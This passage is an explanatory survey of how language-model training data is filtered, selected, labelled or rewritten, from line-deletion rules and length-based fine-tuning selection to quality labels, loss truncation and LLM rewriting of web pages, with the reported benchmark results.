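Gowtham and colleagues conclude that removing lines lets a developer keep more text and get a better model. Their final version had the highest score and kept more text than the FineWeb and DataComp-LM rules, which kept 24.5 and 24.8 billion tokens of the same data. But the last step added six line rules, which can only delete more text, and dropped the banned-word list that C4 used, so the extra 6.2 billion tokens must have come from dropping the list. The 0.77-point improvement could come from either change, or partly from chance, because the team trained only one model per version.

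The pipeline also rejects more pages than its description suggests. In one test on 10,000 crawl files, it first deleted individual lines totaling 1.4 billion tokens. It then rejected pages that had lost over 5% of their words, which removed another 3.0 billion tokens. These were about 15% of the pages that had reached that step.

The full pipeline adds two quality classifiers and keeps a page if either scores it highly enough. One is the DataComp-LM classifier. For the other, the team used pages that resemble the practice questions of the same nine benchmarks as examples of good text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data averaged 51.9 on those benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for one trained on DataComp-LM data. The team removed pages that overlapped with the benchmark questions, but a model should still do better on benchmarks that its data filter was designed around.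 When the pipeline ran without the classifiers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on its output scored only 0.5 points higher than one trained on FineWeb.

Deleting lines should reduce some kinds of copying, since a model that rarely sees "Subscribe now" in the middle of an article is less likely to write it there. But it doesn't correct mistakes in the sentences that remain. On a longer version of the invented hotel page, the line rules would delete the menu and keep the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Deleting the menu might even make that mistake more harmful, because the menu was a clue that the page was carelessly written. The team's benchmarks can't show whether this happens, because they don't require the models to write any text.

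## Fine-tuning examples chosen by length, by score or at random

The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how long and detailed a model's answers are and how many faults they contain. The simplest method is to count tokens and drop the short answers. Other methods use scores from a judge model or from the model being trained. Many of these methods are not worth using because they do no better than choosing examples at random.

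### Reddit summaries of 24 to 48 tokens

People who write long posts on the discussion site Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a free public dataset of about three million such posts to train models to write summaries. Nobody had checked the summaries in the dataset.

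Stiennon and colleagues first removed duplicates, posts on subjects such as suicide, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that most readers would not understand. This left 287,790 posts. They then removed posts whose summaries began with words such as "Edit" or "Update", contained too much profanity, or had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, or 43% of the 287,790. They don't give a separate count for each rule, so the length limits may not account for the whole loss.

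They set the length limits for two reasons. They planned to compare the human summaries with those of models trained on human feedback, which tended to write close to the maximum length, so a fair comparison needed human summaries of similar length. They had also noticed that summaries shorter than 16 tokens were usually poor.

The poor quality of summaries under 16 tokens doesn't justify a minimum of 24 tokens, or any maximum. An invented example is "My landlord kept my deposit for damage that was there when I moved in. Can I sue?" This summary has about 19 tokens and leaves out nothing important, but the 24-token minimum would delete it along with "Help, landlord problem".

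### Why the reward model is a weak check on the length rule

Stiennon and colleagues later checked the rejected summaries with a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer. It gives each summary a score $r$, and the predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

On average, the rejected summaries scored over 0.5 nats (natural-log units) lower than the kept ones. With a difference of 0.5 nats, people should prefer the kept summary about 62 times in 100. By this estimate, the filter removed summaries that were somewhat worse on average, but many of them were as good as those it kept.

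Even this estimate is rough, because the kept and rejected summaries belong to different posts, and the reward model was trained only on pairs of summaries of the same post. Adding 1 to the scores of all summaries of one post would not change any of the model's predictions about such pairs, so its training does not make scores comparable between posts.

The reward model also wasn't independent of the filter. It started from a model that the team had fine-tuned on the kept summaries, and it favoured length. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people and the reward model to choose between the old and new versions. When the improved version was longer, the larger reward model chose it 89% of the time, the same as people did. When the improved version was shorter, people chose it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%. (The main text of the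 paper gives 62.6% for the reward model, and the appendix 66.0%.)

A bias against short summaries could therefore explain some of the 0.5-nat gap, but probably not all of it. The filter also removed summaries of more than 48 tokens, whose scores a bias towards length would have raised, and the reward model does respond to content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. Asking people to rate a sample of kept and rejected summaries would have been a better check. The team also didn't train a model on the unfiltered summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter improved the models' writing.

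Filtering did not help with the team's data for the reward model, which learned from people's choices between summaries. Choices made with little confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out choices by the workers who disagreed most with the researchers didn't help either.

Selecting examples by length also leaves other writing habits in the data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on data from the same project and note in *Human or Synthetic?* that the human summaries often lack a final full stop.

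### The highest scores and the longest answers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested rules for selecting fine-tuning examples from datasets of instructions and answers. One popular dataset, Alpaca, has 52,002 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full dataset, the selected examples, or 9,229 random ones.

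GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the models trained on the selected examples above both alternatives on four sets of test instructions. Human readers compared 160 pairs of answers from the 13-billion-parameter models, preferring the model trained on selected examples 63 times and the full-data model 33 times, with 64 ties. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. With a looser cut-off of 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples, the advantage over the full dataset disappeared on two of the four test sets.

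The full dataset was still better for exam knowledge. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% after training on all the examples, 46.1% after the selected ones and 45.0% after the random ones. On three other benchmarks, the selected examples gave scores less than one point higher than the full dataset did.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that simply keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest answers could compete with selecting examples by ChatGPT's scores. Few of these 1,000 were among the examples ChatGPT had rated highest, and most had a score of only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. Zhao and colleagues also compared the 1,000 longest examples with LIMA, a dataset of 1,000 examples for which other researchers had chosen 750 answers from web forums and written 250 themselves.

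A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA-trained model in 46.3% of direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost in 28.3%. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a much stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.7% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
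| 1,000 with the highest ChatGPT scores | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 from LIMA | 2.7% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 longest | 3.2% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

Every model did better when fine-tuned on the longest answers than on the full dataset, but the longest answers didn't always beat the other selections. For Llama 2 13B, both LIMA and the highest-scoring examples gave better results. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10, the longest answers came first only for Llama 2 7B, by 0.01 points.

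Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added a random baseline and two more datasets: WizardLM, with 70,000 examples written by AI, and Dolly, with 15,000 written by people. Shen reports a winning score, defined as

$$1+\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

GPT-4 judged models trained on chosen examples against models trained on the same number of random ones. The table gives the scores, which range from 0 to 2. A score above 1 means the model trained on chosen examples had more wins than losses. The "varied" examples came in equal numbers from 100 clusters of similar instructions.

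| Dataset and number of examples | Varied | Highest ChatGPT scores | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

Models fine-tuned on the longest answers won in every row, but by much less on WizardLM than on Alpaca. Training on only the 1,000 longest WizardLM answers gave worse results than training on the full dataset. Choosing the longest answers may help most when many of a dataset's answers have little detail.

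Shen also tried choosing the shortest answers. Models trained on them had winning scores of only 0.15 to 0.21 against models trained on the full datasets, which means they lost at least 79% of comparisons. The harm from very short answers is much larger than the benefit of choosing the longest ones. This fits the earlier experiment in which training on short social media posts damaged models' reasoning.

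### Whether judge models simply prefer length

A model trained on long answers writes long answers, and judge models tend to rate long answers higher. On AlpacaEval, the Llama 2 7B model trained on the longest answers wrote answers about three times as long as the full-data model's, so its higher win rate could come from length alone.

One way to correct for this is statistical. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to people's choices between summaries from different sources:

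$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = a_A-a_B+b\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ measure how good the two sources are, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $b$ measures how strongly people favour the longer summary. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of what people would prefer between summaries of equal length. This reduced the preference for the best model over the human summaries by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned one. The correction can go too far when a longer summary is better because it includes more of the post.

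AlpacaEval now offers a similar correction, but Zhao and colleagues' win rates don't include it. The researchers instead lengthened the answers of two Llama 2 7B models, one trained on the full dataset and one on the highest-scoring examples, by preventing them from stopping before 150 tokens. GPT-4 and a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. But forcing a model to continue after it has finished probably makes its answer worse, so this comparison was unfair to the other two models.

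A test with Mistral 7B was fairer because the answers were similar in length. Zhao and colleagues asked the full-data model to write a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest answers. Both judges preferred the model trained on the longest answers. When that model was asked to be brief, they also preferred it to the model trained on the highest-scoring examples, at 158 tokens against 143. In a separate study of Llama 2 7B, people told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on the longest answers, choosing it over the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons, although readers may find such an instruction hard to follow.

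Shen's checks are less convincing. Adding an instruction to ignore length left 94% of GPT-4's verdicts unchanged, but a biased judge might not follow the instruction. Shen also read 50 comparisons won by the model trained on the longest answers. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the extra detail in those 33 was helpful, and found only four comparisons in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. So most of the wins in this sample came from longer answers, and whether that counts as bias depends on whether the user wanted the detail.

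Tests with fixed right answers avoid the problem. Shen averaged seven of them for Llama 2 7B, including school science, exam questions and arithmetic:

| Training examples from Alpaca | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 47.4 |
| All | 46.2 |
| Random subset | 47.9 |
| Varied subset | 47.8 |
| Highest ChatGPT scores | 48.1 |
| Longest answers | 49.9 |

Models fine-tuned on the longest answers scored 2 points higher than those fine-tuned on random ones, while models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers scored only 0.2 points higher. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit on a similar set of tests. Fine-tuning on either the longest or the highest-scoring answers raised the average by about one point over the original model, while fine-tuning on LIMA raised it by almost three.

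A later test used a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, compared full datasets with the 5% of examples that had the longest answers, and with 5% chosen by several other methods. These are average scores on seven benchmarks with fixed right answers:

| Dataset | All examples | Longest 5% | Best earlier alternative | Their own method |
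|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.4 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 | 53.6 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 |

Choosing examples by length again worked well on the original Alpaca dataset, and about as well as the alternatives when the answers were better to begin with. Jia and colleagues did not test a random 5% for comparison, so some of the 10-point gain on Alpaca may have come from training on fewer examples. In Shen's experiment, training on a random subset also gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

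Judge bias therefore explains some, but not all, of the success of long answers. The advantage shrinks in tests that don't reward length, and it depends on the dataset.

### The ratio of answer length to prompt length

In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of a training example. They were its total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, the rarity of the words in the answer, and the response ratio:

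$$\text{response ratio}=\frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

The researchers sampled about 275,000 examples from each of two collections of language tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN. For each measure, they sorted the examples by score and divided them into three groups with the same total number of tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each group, which took 48 training runs. The response ratio was the most reliable predictor of low perplexity on held-out examples. When a judge model scored the written answers, the groups with the highest ratios tended to score well, but the margins of error overlapped heavily in the results shown in most detail.

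The answers in this study were far shorter than those in Alpaca. The table shows the median number of tokens in each part of an example.

| Examples | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, highest ratios | 134.5 | 9 |
| Natural Instructions, the rest | 162.5 | 1 |
| FLAN, highest ratios | 44 | 24.5 |
| FLAN, the rest | 113.5 | 3 |

Many of the low-ratio examples had answers such as "Yes" or "positive", which teach a model little about writing. The result therefore supports removing one-word answers, but doesn't show that an answer of 500 tokens is better than one of 100. High-ratio examples could still be short. In FLAN, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the group with the shortest total length.

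Part of the explanation is that answers make up a larger share of the high-ratio examples. Going by the medians for FLAN, they account for about 36% of the tokens in those examples and under 3% in the rest. With the same total token budget, a model trained on the high-ratio group therefore gets roughly 14 times as many answer tokens to learn from. If every answer token in the held-out examples counts equally, long answers also make up most of the test score, which would favour the same group.

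Necula and colleagues then tested whether the other measures worked only because they were correlated with the response ratio. In Natural Instructions, 49% of the high-ratio examples were also in the group with the most similar prompts and answers. In FLAN, 49% were in the middle group for similarity, which gave the best results. When they removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle group lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the highest similarity and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results barely changed.

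So some of similarity's apparent value came from its overlap with the response ratio, but little of the response ratio's value came from similarity. Such an overlap doesn't explain the results for word rarity. In FLAN, over half of the high-ratio examples were in the group with the rarest words, yet that group didn't give the lowest perplexity. Each run used only one random seed, and the response ratio could itself be a proxy for something else, such as the type of task.

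### Random choice from large pools

Alpaca is small and comes from a single source. Developers of chat models often choose from millions of examples from many sources, and random choice does much better on collections like these. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested methods in which a model scores its own training data, using one collection of over a million examples and another of about 440,000 conversations. Almost none of them beat random choice by a significant margin. Choosing by token length gave steadier gains, especially for a relatively weak model, Llama 3 8B, but it wasn't the best method for every model.

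In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from a pool of 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The table shows average scores for some of their selection methods.

| Method of choosing 10,000 examples | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
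| Random, in equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to sample tasks | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The instruction-following difficulty score compares a model's loss on an answer with and without the instruction, and is high when the instruction doesn't help much. Choosing examples by this score or by highest loss did worse than choosing at random, and worse still with the larger pool. Choosing 10,000 examples keeps the top 5% of a pool of 200,000, but only the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. The stricter cutoff probably selects more examples whose high scores are mistaken, as happens with very strict quality classifiers.

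An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. With the larger pool, choosing examples by instruction-following difficulty instead of at random raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 44.6. It also lowered the score on SQuAD, where the right answer is a short phrase from a passage, from 83.6 to 46.6, a drop that a developer testing only on AlpacaEval would miss.

The method that clearly beat random choice selected examples similar to a few dozen or a few hundred sample tasks, using the model's internal activations to measure similarity. In these tests the sample tasks resembled the benchmark questions, so the method used information that random choice did not. It is useful to a developer who knows what users will ask, but it doesn't measure answer quality.

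In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest that random choice does well because it covers the whole dataset. They compared it with five measures of difficulty on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and random choice was competitive throughout and often the best. To measure coverage, they grouped similar examples into clusters and compared the share of each cluster in the full dataset, $P$, with its share in the chosen subset, $Q$:

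$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

This Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the shares are the same and can't exceed 0.69. Suppose half of a dataset is requests for stories and half is short factual questions. If 90% of the longest answers are stories, the divergence is 0.10, while for a large random sample it would be close to zero.

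Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every case that Pandia and colleagues tested, and subsets with lower divergence gave more accurate models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Larger subsets also cover a dataset better and provide more training, which may account for some of the correlation. A more direct test was to choose one example from each cluster. This did about as well as random choice on the three question sets. On Tülu 3, a very varied mixture, it beat all the other methods when the subset was small, perhaps because a small random sample can miss rare kinds of example.

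### What a length rule gains and loses

A length rule is attractive mainly because it is easy to apply. Counting the tokens in every Alpaca answer takes seconds on an ordinary computer, whereas the AlpaGasus filter needed 52,002 ratings from ChatGPT. The rule is also good at removing answers with little detail, and the evidence for it is strongest on this point.

Choosing examples by length also removes answers that are short because the question was simple. "Canberra" is a complete answer to a question about Australia's capital, but a model that never sees such answers may learn to add several paragraphs about the city. Necula and colleagues warn against using their ratio as a universal filter for this reason. But Zhao and colleagues report that their models still worked well on summarisation, where people prefer concise answers.

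Choosing long responses doesn't separate useful detail from padding or check facts, and it changes the mix of tasks. In Shen's selection from Alpaca, 70% of the instructions began with "write", "generate", "create" or "compose", leaving few examples of classification or factual questions. These studies also used mostly ordinary instructions, so they provide little evidence about training on long chains of reasoning, where extra length may come from a necessary step or a failed attempt.

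Much of the harm comes from keeping only the longest answers. A low minimum length removes the shortest answers without favouring the longest, and a maximum like the one for the Reddit summaries limits padding. Setting the minimum separately for each type of task would keep one-word answers where they are appropriate. These limits would probably bring most of the benefit with less distortion, but none of these studies compared them with taking the longest answers.

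## Labelling or rewriting bad examples instead of removing them

When a filter removes a bad page, the model also loses whatever was useful in it. A developer can instead keep the page and put a quality label in front of it, a short text that tells the model how good the example is. In training, the invented hotel page might then look like this:

> Quality: low. Home | Hotels | Login. The capital of Australia is Sydney. Cheap Sydney hotels. Cheap Sydney hotels. Cheap Sydney hotels.

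A sound page would start with "Quality: high". When someone uses the model, the program puts the good label before the prompt:

> Quality: high. The capital of Australia is

In the mixture account, the label gives the model one more clue, available from the first token, about which kind of text comes next.

The label is only as good as the program that assigns it. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pages is bad, and that the program gives the good label to a fraction $m$ of the bad pages and a fraction $k$ of the good ones. A perfectly fitted model that starts from the good label then writes bad text at the rate

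$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{good label})=\frac{\varepsilon m}{\varepsilon m+(1-\varepsilon)k}$$

If 5% of pages are bad, and the program misses a fifth of them but labels every good page correctly, about 1% of the pages labelled good are bad. A filter that removed every page labelled bad would leave the same 1% in the training data. So with the same scores, labelling can't make a perfectly fitted model's output any cleaner than filtering would. Its possible advantage is that the model has more text to learn from.

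### Toxic text, personal data and code style

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared labelling with filtering and three other methods. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce three things in the models' output: toxic text, personal data such as email addresses, and violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. An automatic checker scored every sentence or line of code. For labelling, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. For filtering, they removed whole documents with poor average scores and repeated the others to reach the same number of training tokens. The other three methods changed the loss to lower the probability of bad passages or give more weight to good ones.

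They then had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. A classifier estimated the probability that each text was toxic, and the average was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, and it beat labelling on code style.

The results for ability were mixed. Labelling slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. Korbak and colleagues treat distance from a much stronger model's predictions as a loss of ability, and filtering produced the largest distance on the personal-data and code tasks. But when given 100 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, only the filtered model matched the ordinarily trained one, and the labelled model did worse.

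Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate labelling's advantage over filtering. The same checkers labelled the training text and scored the output, although this helps filtering too. The labels also applied to single sentences, while the filter removed whole documents. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling documents, so some of the advantage may come from scoring smaller pieces of text.

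They also had another language model search for prompts that would draw out bad text. On the most effective prompts, the ordinary model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model's. The labelled model did worse on the worst published prompts for personal data, writing 0.058 personal details per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. Those prompts were lists of email addresses, and a rate of 0.058 is about one detail every 17 characters. The labelled model was probably just continuing the list, which suggests that a good label doesn't stop a model from copying its prompt.

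Labels worked better when the researchers used them from the start of training. A model trained with labels throughout had a personal-data score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that had ordinary training for the first half and labels for the second.

### Five quality levels

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models on labelled documents, aiming to improve the models' ability. A judge model rated each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label before the document. In another version, they used the judge's one- or two-sentence written critique.

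They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of web pages, mathematics, code and scientific text. Only two collections, one of mathematics and one of code, had labels. Together they made up about 22% of the training tokens. The table compares the model with one trained on the same text without labels.

| Benchmark | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
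| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Harder exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| Reading (RACE) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The 5.6-point gain is large for a change that leaves the text and the loss function alone, but it depends on using a label at test time. In a similar experiment that started from a partly trained model, the model trained with labels averaged 53.1 when given its best label and 46.8 when given none. The model trained without labels also scored 46.8, so training with labels helped little unless a label was also used at test time.

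The gains were much smaller in fine-tuning, at 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data varies less in quality because developers have already selected it carefully.

Using critiques instead of labels raised the partly trained model's average from 53.1 to 55.7. But the researchers chose the best of 50 critiques for these tests and the best of five labels. The unlabelled model also improved, from 46.8 to 49.6, when they prompted it with the best critique. Critiques added 6.1 points over their matching baseline and labels added 6.3, so the model may not have learned any more from the richer feedback.

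### Labels compared with keeping only the top tiers

Cui and colleagues tested filtering on the mathematics collection by continuing to train the same model on documents from the top level only, the top two levels or the top three, for up to eight epochs. Including the lower levels gave better results, and the gap grew with more training. The model trained only on the top level started to get worse after about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, or about 22 billion training tokens by the usual approximation. The whole collection has only 5.9 billion tokens, so the model had read the top-level documents several times by then.

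The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that labelling all the data is better than filtering it, because the filtered sets had labels too. Every document in the top-level set had the same label, so the label carried no information and the set amounted to an ordinary filtered set. The other filtered sets combined a looser filter with labels. A looser filter without labels might have done just as well, since repeating a small, strict set also hurt models in the pretraining comparisons. Separating the two effects would require training on the full and filtered sets both with and without labels.

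### When the "high" label made code fail

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, putting "high" before each problem cut the labelled model's score from 49.6 to 21.8. MBPP runs each program by calling a function with a particular name. With the "high" label, 58.3% of the model's answers used the wrong name, compared with 3.9% without a label. For example, it changed `find_Volume` to `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. Answers with the right name passed 53.9% of the time, slightly more than without a label.

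Cui and colleagues regarded this as a flaw in the test and added the function's first line to the prompt, after which the model used the right name. (Their other MBPP scores, including those in the first table, use this version.) But the original prompt already showed the name, so a user whose program called the function would have had the same problem. The label had taught the model to imitate a style of code even when this meant not following the request.

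| Label | Original MBPP | MBPP with the function's first line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Low | 25.3 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 13.3 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 12.5 | 59.9 |
| High | 21.8 | 59.4 |

With the name fixed, every label improved the score, and "low" worked as well as any other. This may be because only the mathematics and code collections had labels in this training run, so any label, whatever its level, could have led the model to write like those collections. Putting the same label on every document in those collections would test this.

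The choice of label did affect scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, the same model scored 21.2 with the "low" label, 30.9 with no label and 43.9 with "high". In a separate run on code alone, "medium-low" gave the best results, and "high" led to longer programs that more often tried to load unavailable libraries. The judge's rubric covered general writing and didn't cover whether code was correct. A developer therefore has to test which label works best for each task.

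### The cost of labels

Cui and colleagues count the compute for labelling and training together:

$$C = 6\,N_{\text{train}}T_{\text{train}} + 2\,N_{\text{judge}}T_{\text{judge}}$$

The judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Running it once over all the training text for a 7.5-billion-parameter model would add about 13% to the training compute. Labelling only the mathematics and code collections, about 15% of the text, would add about 2%. The judge also generates written reasoning, which can be longer than a short document, so the actual increases are larger. Even so, the researchers found that labelling reached some scores with up to 2.8 times less total compute.

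Labelling adds relatively more compute when the model being trained is small. Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier about as large as the model they were training, so by the same formula labelling added about a third to the training compute. Filtering on the same scores would take just as much compute, so this is an argument against compute-heavy scoring in general.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

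In 2020, Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which uses the model's own loss to decide which examples to skip, so it needs no separate judge. They used the loss because, in their headline dataset, over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the source text.

Training starts on all the data, because an untrained model predicts everything badly and its losses can't be used to judge quality. This stage also lets the model learn grammar and vocabulary from the flawed headlines. The program then records the losses on the last 10,000 examples and skips any new example whose loss is above a cut-off. For the headlines, the researchers set the cut-off so that the program skipped 60% of examples.

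People rated how much of the information in each generated headline came from the article:

| Headlines | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, choosing among low-loss samples | 3.79 |
| Written by people | 3.63 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, plain sampling | 2.96 |

The standard errors were about 0.05, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance in the ratings. But the best result also relied on generating many headlines and picking one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss, which made the headlines much less varied. Without that step, truncation raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered the variety score from 0.98 to 0.88. On both scores, 1 means the headlines are indistinguishable from human ones.

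An example with a high loss is hard to predict but not necessarily bad, so truncation would also skip an accurate headline about an unusual event. It would miss consistent faults, which are easy to predict. In the translation experiments, a copied sentence was easy to predict once the copying had begun, so truncation would probably keep it and might skip some correct translations instead.

### Rewriting poor web pages

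A language model can also improve bad text before training. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from web pages that had passed fixed rules but not a quality classifier. Llama 3.3 70B was asked to work out the purpose of each page, reason about how to achieve it, and write a better version. The researchers then used a classifier to select the best 10% of the rewritten pages and mixed them with the best 10% of the originals. About 82% of the added pages came from originals that the quality filter would have discarded.

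The table shows average scores on the 22 tasks from DataComp-LM. Within each column, the models trained on the same total number of tokens.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
| Equal amounts of both | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Best originals from twice as many pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

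Training on rewritten pages alone gave worse results than training on good original pages, but adding them to the originals helped. Nguyen and colleagues report that a mixture of 60% original and 40% rewritten text improved the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 1.3 points, while a 50/50 mixture improved it by only 0.2.

Some of these gains probably come from knowledge already in Llama, the rewriting model. One page was spam, a jumble of rare words and the phrase "insert excel into onenote". The rewritten version was a clear guide to putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Almost none of the guide's content came from the page, so training on it is more like learning from Llama than recovering information from the original. Rewriting could also introduce false claims. The researchers found that models trained on the mixture did better on tests of truthfulness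 and general knowledge, but did not check the rewritten pages for errors.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, found that rewriting helped much less with low-scoring text than with high-scoring text. They took 10 billion tokens of each from Portuguese web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite every page in four styles. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set. Rewriting raised the model's average score from 37.7 to 41.0 with the high-scoring text, but only from 35.2 to 35.8 with the low-scoring text. Unrewritten high-scoring pages therefore worked better than low-scoring pages plus their rewritten versions.

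The rewriting methods may explain the different results. Almeida and colleagues used a much smaller rewriter and asked it to preserve the content. They don't describe filtering its output. Nguyen and colleagues let a larger model add material, then discarded 90% of what it wrote. The Portuguese experiment also has weaknesses. Each result comes from one run, and the models trained without rewritten text repeated the same 10 billion tokens, so some of the gain from rewriting may come from more varied training data. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on unmodified low-scoring text as on rewritten high-scoring text.

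Rewriting can also lose information. The larger Portuguese model scored 48.2 on general knowledge with the original high-scoring text and 44.8 with the rewritten versions added. *RePro* (2025) addresses this by training a rewriter with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the original page, but it still filters the rewritten pages for quality.

Rewriting takes far more compute than labelling. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that generating 100 billion tokens takes 88,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and they generated about 400 billion. By the compute formula above, writing a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes over three times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. They kept only a tenth of the text, so each token they kept took over 30 times as much compute to produce as to train on. Developers can spread this compute over many models by training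 them on the same text.

These pretraining studies measure benchmark scores, so they don't show whether rewriting makes a model copy fewer faults. The best evidence for that is still Xue and colleagues' experiment with rewritten Python functions. Rewriting a web page could also make an error harder to notice, for instance by putting the hotel page's claim about Sydney in a polished article.

### Models that can still write bad text

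A model trained with labels learns to write bad text as well as good text. If someone puts the bad label before a prompt, the model should produce more of the faults the developer wanted to avoid. A company that controls how people use its model can add the good label itself and block the bad one, but it can't do this once it has released the model's weights.

Keeping a model's ability to produce a fault may be harmless when the fault is clumsy prose, and useful when the model has to recognise the fault. In an earlier experiment, adding some toxic text to pretraining made toxicity easier to correct later. Removing the bad examples makes more sense when the developer doesn't want the model to have the ability at all.

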